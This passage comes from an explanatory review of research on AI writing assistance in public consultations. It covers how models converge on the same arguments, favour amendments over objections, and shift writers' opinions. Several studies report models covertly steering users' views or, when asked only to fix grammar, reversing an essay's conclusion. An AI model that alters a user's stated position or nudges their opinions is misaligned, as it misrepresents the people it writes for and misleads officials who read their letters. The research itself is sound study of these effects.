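*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison using essays from two publications whose editors asked several writers the same question. Room for Debate, a *New York Times* feature that ended in 2018, supplied 1,039 short essays from 195 debates on subjects such as veganism, flood insurance and overcrowded national parks. *Boston Review*, a magazine of politics and ideas, supplied 448 longer replies from 61 forums. The researchers left out questions whose answers change quickly, because the models wrote years after most of the human writers.

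Five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7) wrote 23,381 essays without access to the web. They worked under three conditions:

- **Plain:** the model saw only the debate question and wrote one essay at a time.
- **Varied:** a single request asked the model for a whole set of essays that differed as widely as possible.
- **Guided:** the model received one contributor's main argument, tone and an anonymous description, and wrote from that person's point of view.

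Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then picked out the main and supporting arguments of every essay and rated how much each pair of arguments overlapped. Pairs that were equivalent or overlapped strongly counted as matches. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of main arguments by hand, and Gemini's judgments agreed with each researcher's on 93% of the pairs.

Some independent evidence supports using a model as the judge. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, showed people 105 pairs of answers and asked whether the two differed in a meaningful way. When models were given the kind of difference that mattered for each task, their judgments correlated with people's majority view at 0.9 or more. The correlation was about 0.8 for software that measures similarity of meaning and about 0.65 for a comparison of vocabulary. The Change.org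 study's similarity score, which covered whole texts, may therefore be less informative about content than a judge that compares arguments one by one.

Kim and colleagues' main measure is the unique rate, the share of arguments in a sample that no other text in the sample substantially repeats. Suppose five people each make one argument about a congestion charge. Three want exemptions for small firms, one wants night buses, and one wants heavier vehicles to pay more. Two of the five arguments are unique, so the rate is 0.4.

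A larger sample offers more chances of a match, so a fair comparison needs samples of equal size. Kim and colleagues calculate the expected rate for a random sample of *m* arguments from a group of *g*. If an argument matches *d* others in the group, the chance that a sample containing it includes none of them is

C(*g* − 1 − *d*, *m* − 1) / C(*g* − 1, *m* − 1)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The unique rate is the average of this chance over all the arguments in the group. In a sample of two, a letter about exemptions has four possible partners, two of which don't match it, so its chance is 2/4. The letters about night buses and charging by weight are always unique. The rate at this sample size is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1)/5, or 0.7.

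With samples of up to five, 65.3% of people's main arguments in the *New York Times* debates were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' in the plain condition. In *Boston Review* the rates were 78.6% and 18.4%. When one debate asked what is lost and gained as Silicon Valley shapes Washington, all five models answered that technical experts would modernise government services but that the industry's influence threatened democratic accountability. About 77% of the models' arguments in the *New York Times* debates matched something a contributor had written.

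Models might have read the old debates during training, but six *Boston Review* forums from May 2025 onwards were too recent for at least one model to have seen. In those forums, the rates were 84.0% for people and 35.6% for models, so the gap was smaller but still wide.

The 3.4% figure probably overstates how similar real users' drafts would be. Each model wrote several plain essays for every debate, but the researchers compared only its most typical argument with the other models' most typical arguments, which leaves out any variety among a model's other answers. The comparison does show that switching to another company's model probably won't change the central argument a user is most likely to get.

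### What happens when users ask for variety

The models produced varied essays when asked to. The share of main arguments unique within one model's set was 45% for GPT, 53% for MiniMax, 58% for Claude, 63% for DeepSeek and 82% for Gemini. The comparable figure for all the human contributors to a debate was 62%.

A model can produce varied arguments and still miss many that people make. A typical model's set of varied arguments covered 50% to 55% of the distinct human arguments in a *New York Times* debate. All five models together covered 74% overall, with 98% coverage of the arguments that several people had made and 68% of those that only one person had made. The models most often missed narrow proposals and points tied to a particular example.

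In the debate on whether overcrowded national parks should restrict access, one of the four human contributors proposed raising entrance fees to reduce crowding and pay for overdue maintenance. None of the five models proposed this, even when asked for variety. All five proposed restricting access through a reservation system to put preservation first, which none of the four people had argued for. An official would have needed to read both the people's essays and the models' to see both options.

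By a rough comparison, one model asked for variety anticipated people's arguments better than their fellow contributors did. It covered 50% to 55% of the arguments, while the other contributors covered only about 38%, since 62% matched nobody else's in the same debate. The five models together also found two-thirds of the arguments that only one person had made, which is considerable support for the view that models could widen the range of arguments.

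However, people get this benefit only if they ask for a set of different answers and read them. If a hundred shopkeepers each asked for one letter, as in the plain condition, officials would receive the typical argument many times, even though the same models could have supplied dozens of others.

### Supporting reasons for a fixed position

Organisations often agree on a position before drafting, so the guided condition more closely resembles how they use a model. Kim and colleagues examined this condition in 16 debates where at least three people and all five models had reached the same main argument. They compared the supporting arguments twice, first counting strong overlaps as matches and then only equivalent arguments.

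| Essays compared | Unique rate, strong overlaps count | Unique rate, only equivalents count |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.0% | 94.9% |
| Models, plain | 9.1% | 60.6% |
| Models, varied | 22.9% | 81.0% |
| Five models, guided by the same person | 6.8% | 56.4% |
| One model, guided by different people | 18.4% | 72.7% |

When several people with the same position gave that position to one model, the reasons in its essays were more varied than in the plain condition but less than half as varied as the reasons people gave themselves. Giving a model a person's position and background also did little to help it find that person's reasons. Each model's guided essays covered 44% to 47% of the supporting arguments people had used, compared with 37% to 44% for plain essays.

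The gap between people and models persists under both definitions of a match, but the absolute rates depend heavily on the definition. If only equivalent arguments count as repeats, most of the models' reasons differed from one another. For policy options, the stricter definition may sometimes be better. In one pair that the researchers classed as a strong overlap, the first essay recommended sustainable seafood through transparency and science-based regulation, as well as a shift to other species. The second recommended that people eat different fish and dismissed eco-labels as flawed. A fisheries minister might well treat these as two options.

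The 16 debates are also ones where all the models had converged on one argument, so supporting arguments may usually be less similar than they were in these debates.

People tended to give more concrete reasons than models did. One contributor to a debate on cybersecurity wanted companies to use complex passwords and patch their software frequently, while a model wrote about costs that spread beyond the company responsible. Models were also more likely to use the same reasons on both sides of a question. In 26 debates with strong supporters and opponents, 12.7% of the supporting arguments in a pair of opposed model essays matched, compared with 6.5% for people. But the models' essays moved sooner from reasons to a proposal. In the *New York Times* debates, a paragraph of support led directly to a proposal 29% of the time in plain model essays and 12% of the time in people's. A model might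 therefore help someone who has a complaint but doesn't know what to ask for, although it may suggest the same request to everyone.

The guided essays were written without the facts a real author would supply. A model that starts from a person's complete text has more of that person's material to use. Inoshita and colleagues had GPT-5 mini revise 1,375 student essays on car-free cities and the US electoral college, using three different prompts. Revision removed 70% to 78% of the variation in the essays' cohesion, but their treatment of different perspectives became more varied. A more specific prompt also increased the variation in depth of argument. These are measures of structure, so we can't tell from them whether the revised essays made the same recommendations.

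### How editors may have inflated the human figures

*Room for Debate* invited its contributors, and *Boston Review* commissioned its replies. Editors who want a lively debate look for people who will disagree, and have little reason to print the same argument twice. In contrast, people who respond to a consultation volunteer, and many belong to the same few groups.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 60% of the public would make the same argument about a congestion charge and everyone else would each make a different one. The expected unique rate in a random sample of five people is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4<sup>4</sup>, or about 42%. An editor who picks one person with the common argument and four others gets a rate of 100% from the same public.

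The human rate of 65.3% comes from an edited panel, so it is a poor estimate of how varied ordinary consultation responses are. Kim and colleagues do not discuss this in their limitations. The true gap between people and models in a consultation could be much smaller than 62 percentage points. The varied condition may be the fairer comparison with an edited panel, because there the models, too, were told to differ, and two of the five matched or exceeded the human rate.

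Editors' choices cannot fully explain why people's arguments varied more than the models' did. Editors had no influence on the models, whose typical arguments were nearly always the same. The gap in supporting reasons also appeared among people who shared a main argument, where editors' wish to print both sides would matter less. Editors might still have chosen those people for their different professions, so only a comparison with people who volunteered their views can rule out the editors' influence.

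### Predicting the comments on US rules

Spangher and colleagues made such a comparison with DOCKETBench, a test built from 558 of the rulemakings in their collection. They chose proposals with 5 to 100 provisions and at least three relevant claims from commenters. Commenters made 43,371 distinct claims about these proposals. Each model read the provisions and listed the claims it expected the public to make. This task differs from drafting for one author, and the models received no material from a real author.

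Software retrieved the three real claims closest in meaning to each model claim. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled each pair as the same, related, different or opposing, and only pairs labelled the same counted as matches. Spangher and colleagues report precision, the share of model claims that people also made, and recall, the share of people's claims that the model also made. Recall can be higher than precision because one model claim about a short deadline may match complaints from ten commenters.

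The researchers tried several ways of improving the result. They prompted the model to write as each of seven personas and pooled the claims: industry, labour, advocacy, expert body, government, law firm and individual. In another version, they showed the model two real comments as examples. In the retrieval version, they gave it the three most relevant facts from a database of studies, statutes and figures that people had cited in other rulemakings.

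| Model and prompt | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, basic | 19.6% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, seven personas | 19.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, example comments | 19.9% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, retrieved facts | 21.2% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5, basic | 18.1% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5, seven personas | 20.3% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5, example comments | 20.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5, retrieved facts | 24.7% | 28.6% |
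| Llama 3.3 70B, basic | 30.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, seven personas | 32.5% | 45.6% |

Recall rose sharply with personas mostly because they produced more claims. GPT-5 mini's seven personas together produced about three times as many claims as the basic prompt, which gave them more chances to match a real claim. A persona's claims were hardly more likely to match those of its own group than those of other groups. Personas did affect which side the model took. GPT-5 agreed with labour unions on 76% of the points they both raised when it wrote as a government body, but on only 51% when it wrote as an individual citizen.

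Each persona was a short description used once per proposal, and the researchers note that more elaborate prompting might do better. The result suggests that a real union would do better to tell a model what its members said than to tell it to "write as a labour union".

Retrieved facts raised GPT-5's precision from 18% to 25%, more than any persona did. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models lack information more than instructions. The model's claims became more like people's, but they covered fewer of the claims people made, so recall fell from 38% to 29%.

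The number of claims GPT-5 mini wrote could explain some of the low precision, but it can't be the main reason. The model wrote about 47 claims per rulemaking, whether people had made three or nearly 13,000. In a quarter of the rulemakings, people made 16 claims or fewer, so no more than about a third of the model's claims could match if they were all different. But precision hardly changed when the researchers limited the model to a fixed number of claims, even as few as five.

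It is harder to know what a good score would be, because the researchers do not report how many of one commenter's claims other commenters also made. People who comment on the same rule often raise points nobody else does, which is why their comments are worth reading. A precision of 20% would be close to a typical person's if that person scored 25%, but far below it if they scored 70%.

These results give little sign that a more capable model would do better. GPT-5 had lower precision than the much weaker GPT-4o mini (20.5%), and the highest precision came from Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model. Kim and colleagues found convergence in much newer models.

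### Amendments instead of objections

The models' claims differed most from people's in the action requested of agencies. Requests for a modification made up 85.9% of GPT-5 mini's claims, compared with 43.8% of people's. Outright opposition to a provision made up 5.1% of the model's claims and 30.4% of people's, while support made up 2.2% and 12.2%. Arguments from values such as fairness made up 4.5% of the model's claims and 26.6% of people's.

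Rejecting a proposal is also a policy option, and officials may need to hear it. If thousands of respondents sent drafts like these unchanged, an agency might conclude that the public broadly accepted a rule and wanted the details adjusted. Kim and colleagues found a weaker form of the same tendency. In debates with two clear sides, 63% of plain model essays took a strong position, compared with 76% of essays written by people.

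The wording of the prompt may explain part of the difference. Spangher and colleagues asked for concrete points about specific provisions and told the model to refer to particular requirements and thresholds, which makes proposed amendments more likely. The commenters had no such instructions, and a shopkeeper who asks a model to oppose a charge will presumably get a letter that opposes it. The figures also combine very different changes, since clarifying a definition and halving a fee would presumably both count as modifications.

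### Which groups the models agree with

Spangher and colleagues measured how often models agreed with different groups of commenters, counting only pairs in which a model and a commenter made a point about the same thing. Most models agreed most with government bodies and least with labour unions (65% and 48% for GPT-5 mini). GPT-5 agreed most with industry (68%) and least with labour unions (61%). Randomly chosen human commenters agreed with other commenters on the same proposal 75% of the time.

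Part of the labour gap comes from subject matter, because about three-quarters of labour's claims concerned safety, and the models were less likely to agree with safety claims from any group. The models also argued both sides of a third of labour's claims, about twice the rate for other groups.

But the evidence that models are unusually hostile to labour is weak. Other commenters also disagreed with unions more than with anyone else. In a comparison across different rulemakings, people's claims agreed with labour's 14% of the time and with other groups' 23% to 36% of the time. The researchers write in their main text that models oppose labour even more than other commenters do, but in their appendix they report no such difference against these baselines. Within a single rulemaking, they had only six human pairs that involved labour, far too few to settle the question.

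Each group's share of the claims that models reproduced was within a few percentage points of its share of the real claims. The models omitted unions' subjects no more often than industry's, but they contradicted unions more often.

The automated judge adds some uncertainty. A person who checked 52 of its labels agreed with 87% of them, but when four other models reviewed a sample of the pairs that GPT-4o mini had called opposing, they confirmed only 18% to 33% and relabelled most of the rest as related. Two further judges found the same low agreement with labour but ranked the models differently, so the overall ranking of models is not reliable.

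### Points that no commenter made

Between 55% and 63% of the models' claims made a point that no commenter had made about a subject that commenters had raised. Another 8% to 17% had no close counterpart in the comments. These claims could be options that officials would otherwise never have heard, or they could be filler.

Some of the evidence suggests that models produce filler. Most of GPT-5 mini's claims were procedural. Spangher and colleagues give as typical examples that a provision lacks clarity or has too little detail on implementation, which a model can say about almost any rule. Only 1% of the claims produced with the basic prompts cited a statute, compared with 16% of people's claims.

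However, the models commented on 78% to 99% of the provisions in a proposal when given the basic prompt or most of the variants, whereas people commented on 46%. Fan and Yao had found that people left nearly all of the EPA's proposed obligations unchallenged. A model that reads every paragraph could find a problem that no resident or lawyer noticed. The national parks debate also shows that a model can add an option that a government could adopt, in this case a reservation system.

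The matching method may also hide some agreement. The judge compared each claim with only the three closest real claims, so it would miss a match further down the list in a rulemaking with thousands of comments. Someone who knows the rule would have to read a sample of the unmatched claims to tell new options from filler, marking those that propose a workable change the agency had not considered. Doing the same for people's unmatched claims would show whether models or people produce more of these new options.

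### Differences between models in Sweden

DOCKETBench compares each model with people but does not show how much models differ from one another. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, before Sweden's September 2026 election. They used 107 proposals, such as adopting the euro or taxing meat, nearly all from online questionnaires that match voters with parties.

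To turn the issues into realistic requests, they used 77 templates from IssueBench, a collection of 3,916 that Röttger and colleagues had derived from what users actually ask models to write. The templates included policy briefs, letters, speeches and press releases. Each request came in three versions, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. That made 24,717 requests for each of six models, or 148,302 responses.

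Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how far each response favoured the proposal, from −2 (fully against) to +2 (fully in favour), and the researchers averaged the ratings for each issue. On neutral requests, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral tended to favour the same proposals more than the rest. Each one's average correlation with the five other models was about 0.8.

ChatGPT ranked the issues in much the same order (a correlation of 0.77), but on 77 of the 107 issues at least half of its responses were neutral or ambivalent. xAI's Grok differed most from the other models, with an average correlation of 0.63. It favoured requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, scoring +1.2, while the other five averaged almost zero. On introducing a third legal gender, it scored −0.5, compared with +0.8 for the others.

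These results qualify the near-total convergence reported in *Argument Collapse*, which did not include Grok. Two people who give different models the same neutral request may get opposite advice on migration or gender. This difference reduces convergence much only if enough people use the unusual model. If 95 of 100 respondents use models with similar profiles, five letters from Grok users will add some disagreement, but most of the letters will still be alike.

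The researchers also wrote every proposal themselves, so the study measured how the models responded to those proposals, not the range of options the models would suggest. Two models could both favour a tax on meat but suggest quite different ways of designing it, or they could take opposite sides without either mentioning an alternative.

Some requests meant to be neutral were also slanted. One asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites a case in favour. This may help explain why no model wrote mostly opposing text on any of the 107 issues, and Bruinsma and colleagues acknowledge that the wording and choice of proposals could have had that effect. They also have not finished checking the automated ratings against human ones.

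The models followed the request's direction in 83% to 93% of responses when it presented an idea as good, and in 97% to 99% when it presented one as bad. Their default stance therefore matters most for people who have not yet decided what they want.

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had versions of GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok allocate social budgets for Spain and Germany. All the models shared a pattern of allocation in both countries. GPT-4o and DeepSeek gave the two countries nearly the same allocations, even though the request described each country's circumstances. Charities in Spain and Germany that relied on these two models might therefore recommend much the same priorities to governments with different problems.

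### Why models favour common arguments

Raters' preferences are one possible cause of similar proposals, because post-training makes models give the answers raters prefer more often. Developers often do this with a reward model, a program that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them.

Kim and colleagues tested two reward models and four other automated evaluators on 102 debates that contained both common and unique arguments. All six favoured the common ones. Among the human essays, one reward model rated those with a common argument higher in 75% of the debates, and the other in 67%. When a person's essay and a language model's essay had the same main argument, both reward models rated the language model's essay higher in every debate that had a clear winner.

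No people took part in this test, although both reward models had learned from human preferences. Common arguments may also be better on average, because an evaluator that scored only argument quality favoured them too, in 62% of debates for the human essays. The researchers did not train a model on these scores, so they showed that the incentive exists but not how much convergence it causes.

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* attributes the pattern to training data rather than post-training. It argues that a pattern shared by several companies' models cannot come from any one company's post-training, and that housing and youth unemployment get far more public discussion than pensions. But companies also use similar post-training methods, as *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* points out, so a shared pattern fits both explanations.

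Running the same debates on models before and after post-training would help to separate the two. If the unique rate fell sharply after post-training, developers could raise it by changing what they reward. If it was already low, the models would have learned the common arguments from published text, and users who wanted different arguments would have to supply them.

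## Whether writers keep their own position when a model drafts

Similar drafts would do little harm if people always rewrote them to match what they already wanted, but research on anchoring gives some reason to doubt that they would. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, so about 36% of the gap between the random numbers carried over into the estimates. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

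A draft letter contains arguments, unlike a number on a wheel, so a writer who moves towards it may have learned something and changed her mind. She may also accept the draft whatever she thinks of it, because it is ready to send. Or she may edit it too little, so that her letter stays closer to the draft than one she would have written alone.

Suppose two groups of shopkeepers answer a consultation on a congestion charge. One group's drafts propose a charge of £10 and the other's £16. In each group, 40% send the draft unchanged and the rest rewrite it, which narrows the average difference between the two groups' rewritten letters to £1. Across all the letters, the groups differ by £3 on average, half the difference between the drafts. Acceptance accounts for £2.40 of this (40% of £6) and insufficient adjustment for 60p (60% of £1). A private survey would show whether the shopkeepers' opinions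 had moved as well. A shopkeeper who has changed her mind will repeat the draft's view at a public meeting, where one who merely accepted the draft can still give her own.

### Opinionated autocomplete

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) measured both what people wrote and what they thought afterwards. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad. Whenever these participants paused, a suggestion appeared, and they could accept it word by word or keep typing.

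Independent raters judged each sentence, and the researchers scored it 1 if it called social media good for society, −1 if it called social media bad and 0 otherwise. Each version of the assistant moved the average score about 0.29, or half a standard deviation, towards its own side. Haste explains part of this, as the shift was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions and took only 11.5% entirely from the model.

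In a later survey, 45% of the people who had used the assistant that favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Each assistant shifted survey answers by about 0.2 standard deviations, less than half the shift in the text. Much of the slant in the text therefore probably came from people accepting suggestions or adjusting them too little, rather than from changing their minds. Jakesch and colleagues asked about people's earlier opinions only at the end, when the assistant had already affected their answers. This weakens comparisons between people who agreed and disagreed with the assistant, but not the main result, which relies on random assignment.

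In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) reexamined 1,291 of these writing sessions to see whether the suggestions also influenced the words people typed themselves. They sorted the text into 20 topics, such as addiction, loneliness and contact with friends. The odds that an essay covered a topic were 3.97 times as high when the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it. When the researchers counted only the text people had written themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

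In the experiment by Bhat and colleagues, the model's topics turned up in sentences the model did not write, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring insufficient adjustment. However, the assistant continued whatever the participant had begun, so someone who started a sentence about loneliness would tend to get suggestions about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is not strictly causal.

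They also interviewed 19 new participants while replaying each person's writing session. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions. A third rejected the suggestions but wrote rebuttals to them, so the model still influenced what that person wrote about. Participants tended to ask themselves whether they agreed with a suggestion rather than what they themselves thought, and they felt in control because they could always delete it.

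A writer's agreement with a policy option in a model's draft is weak evidence that it is the option she would prefer. For example, a shopkeeper may sincerely agree with a draft that asks for an exemption for small firms, and so never think of the evening discount she would have liked better.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied whether a model's suggestions change writers' opinions in two experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, some wrote with suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, and some read a list of the model's arguments before writing alone (design described in Dolan 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). On a five-point scale, people who had the suggestions were nearly half a point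 closer to the model's position afterwards than those who wrote alone. The list had a smaller effect, so the information in the arguments cannot explain the whole shift.

About 30% of the people shown suggestions accepted none of the suggested words, and their opinions shifted too, so accepted text cannot have caused their shift. But these people selected themselves by ignoring the suggestions, so comparing them with the whole control group is less reliable than the main comparison.

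To address a weakness in the 2023 study, the second experiment recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions moved people's opinions towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the control group's opinions did not change. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so the shifts may not last until a person answers a second consultation.

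In all these experiments, the researchers told the model to take a side. An ordinary chatbot has no such instruction. A campaign could build one into its own drafting tool, however, much as Philip Morris offered tobacco customers a menu of mostly sympathetic arguments. The assistants in the experiments supplied short passages, while many people ask a chatbot for a whole letter. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a paper on gender bias in predictive text, cites earlier research in which longer suggestions had more influence on the opinions people expressed. Complete drafts might therefore have a larger effect than autocomplete.

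### Neutral essays and altered conclusions

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied longer drafts from a model that nobody had told to take a side. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked. Twenty-eight used it lightly or not at all, and the other 27 had it write much of their essay. GPT-4o then classified each essay by which side it took.

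The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users of the model than among people who wrote without it. This increase is relative, so if 30% of the essays written without the model had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

Access to the model was assigned at random, but heavy users chose to rely on it. Suppose 18 of the 55 people with access had no firm view about money, so they would have written a neutral essay anyway. Such people have a good reason to let a model write, so suppose 15 of them became heavy users. Then 56% of heavy users' essays would be neutral, compared with 33% in a typical control group. That is a 70% increase, even though the model changed nobody's position. If this were the explanation, light users would have written unusually few neutral essays. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would preserve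 the randomisation, though it would dilute any effect of heavy use.

The experiment mostly shows what people accepted, since it measured the essays they handed in. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs, but were about as satisfied with them. The questionnaires covered matters like these and attitudes to language models, so they cannot show whether heavy users privately held firmer views than their essays expressed.

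A more cautious writer might finish a text alone and ask a model only to edit it. To study this use, Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, about self-driving cars. Each student had received comments from an expert and revised the essay by hand. The researchers gave the original essays and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from revising the essay generally to correcting only its grammar. They compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

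Software that compares texts by meaning showed that the students' revisions made small changes in meaning, in many directions, while the models' revisions made larger changes, mostly in the same direction. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, which removes much of the first person from a text.

Some edits also changed the argument. One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It still concluded that America was not ready, at least until the country could introduce the cars efficiently. A similar edit to a consultation response could turn an objection into conditional support.

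Abdulhai and colleagues give examples of such reversals but do not count them, so the share of edited essays that changed sides is unclear. The expert comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so they could have prompted some changes of substance. They cannot be the whole cause, because the emotional tone of the essays changed even more when the models worked without them. No person reviewed the edits, so the test shows how much a writer would have to catch but does not measure how much writers miss.

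### Röttger and colleagues' political paragraphs

Writers who get the chance to review a model's text seem to catch little. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with a total of 2,939 writers, all UK adults. In the main study, 1,501 writers each responded to three political propositions from a pool of 100. They rated their agreement with each from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the writer's own paragraph. All three models date from 2025 and are well behind today's best.

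The researchers asked the writers to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed it only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were minor. When asked which version they would rather use to explain their opinion, they chose the model's 63% of the time and their own 16% of the time, and otherwise had no preference. Convenience is unlikely to explain this preference, because they had already written their own paragraph. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the model's version, they said it reflected their opinion better.

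Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that a model had written any of them. The main comparison left out cases where the writer preferred their own version. On scales from 0 to 100, the model's help made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. It also made the writing seem 23.4 points more informative, in line with the quality gains that Arsenault and Kreps found.

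Writers also seemed more alike when a model assisted them. Ratings of how confident they seemed had a standard deviation of 24.1 for the human paragraphs and 20.5 for the assisted ones. Writers near the bottom of the range gained 18.3 points, while those near the top gained 2.6. The researchers found a similar narrowing in 22 of their 29 ratings. These ratings measure impressions of the writers, so they don't show that people proposed the same policy options.

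Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with the writers' descriptions of themselves, and found that the model's help had made the impressions less accurate. This makes it less likely that the models were expressing strong opinions their users had put badly, because readers should then have understood the writers better.

The study does not separate acceptance from insufficient adjustment, or test whether anyone changed their mind. It probably understates the model's influence on ideas, because participants had to form an opinion, list reasons and write a paragraph before seeing the draft. Forming an opinion first may give only partial protection. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. When it differed from theirs, they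 switched about a third of the time.

Giving the model more text reduced the changes in readers' impressions. Across 20 of the ratings, the average change was 10.5 points when the model received only a number, 10.2 when it received a list of reasons, 6.0 when it improved a full paragraph, and 4.8 when it rewrote one. A person who gives a model a few notes may therefore get a letter that misrepresents them almost as much as one based on a single number. These averages include welcome changes, such as greater clarity, as well as unwelcome ones.

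Röttger and colleagues also found, in a study of 7,996 readers, that assisted paragraphs shifted opinions by 1.4 points more on a scale of 0 to 100 than the writers' own paragraphs did. The advantage came from the paragraphs in which the model had changed readers' impressions most. If officials respond the same way, they may give extra weight to the letters that represent their authors least well. On Change.org, however, better-written petitions did not attract more support.

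### Warnings, prompts and reranking

Writers told Röttger and colleagues that they were happy for a model to make their writing clearer but not to make their politics seem more extreme. The researchers therefore tested a warning on 669 new writers. Some had to acknowledge a notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, some saw a notice about AI's benefits, some saw both, and some saw neither. No notice significantly changed how often writers edited the model's paragraph or preferred it. Each group made only about 500 choices, so the study could have missed a change of around five percentage points in the editing rate.

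Williams-Ceci and colleagues also failed to stop the bias from affecting people's opinions. They told some participants about it before the writing task and others immediately afterwards, but "nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

Warnings have worked in other settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. ChatGPT persuaded people less when they believed it was politically biased. Some participants had read that its training data favoured sources from the party they opposed, which is a stronger reason for distrust than a general notice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a warning reduced how much of an AI's bias people absorbed while classifying tissue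 samples. That task has correct answers, but a writer who reads a plausible paragraph about immigration has nothing obvious to check it against.

Röttger and colleagues then tried to change the model's output instead of the writer's behaviour. They tested two remedies against ordinary drafting with 769 more writers, using models that had received only a list of reasons. One remedy was a 113-word instruction that described the problem and told the model to preserve the writer's position. The other was reranking, in which software generates several drafts and chooses one by score.

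Two specially trained reward models supplied the scores. One read the writer's list of reasons and predicted where readers would place the writer's own paragraph between 0 (fully against the proposition) and 100 (fully in favour). The other made the same prediction for each of the model's drafts. If *h* is the prediction for the writer's paragraph and *y* the prediction for a draft, the difference in extremity is

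*δ* = |*y* − 50| − |*h* − 50|

The software chose the draft with the smallest penalty, which was 0.688 × *δ* when the draft was more extreme than the writer and 0.448 × |*δ*| when it was more moderate. The weights reflect the share of writers who objected to each kind of change. Suppose the writer's paragraph would score 70, and two drafts score 78 and 60. The first draft has a *δ* of 8 and a penalty of 0.688 × 8, or 5.5. The second has a *δ* of −10 and a penalty of 0.448 × 10, or 4.5. The software therefore picks the second, more moderate draft, even though it is further from the writer's position.

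| Method | Added extremity (points out of 100) | Writers who preferred the model's paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drafting | 7.4 | 58.9% |
| Instruction to preserve the position | 6.2 | – |
| Reranking | 3.4 | 48.8% |

The difference between the instruction and ordinary drafting could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). Reranking cut the added extremity by more than half, but it also made the drafts less popular. Readers tend to see firm, clear writing as more extreme, so reranking removed some of the confidence and clarity that writers liked. A company competing for users would have little reason to adopt reranking.

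Reranking also works better on average than it does for each person. The reward model given the writer's reasons missed the true rating by about 9 points on average, which is more than the distortion it was meant to correct. The formula uses only distance from the midpoint, so a draft that scored 30 would count as a perfect match for a writer at 70. Drafts based on the writer's own reasons would rarely fall on the wrong side of the midpoint, but the formula would be risky in a tool with less information. The formula also doesn't check whether a draft keeps the change the writer asked for, since a resident who wants night buses and one who wants the charge abolished could both score 20.

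### More neutral or more extreme

Abdulhai and colleagues found that essays became more neutral, while Röttger and colleagues found that writers seemed more extreme. The two studies differed in almost everything that could affect their results.

| | Abdulhai and colleagues | Röttger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer an open question about money and happiness | Give an opinion on a political proposition |
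| What the model received | Whatever the participant typed | The writer's rating, reasons or full paragraph |
| Model users compared | People who chose to rely on it heavily | Writers who did not prefer their own version |
| Measure | Share of essays that took neither side | How extreme the writer seemed to readers |

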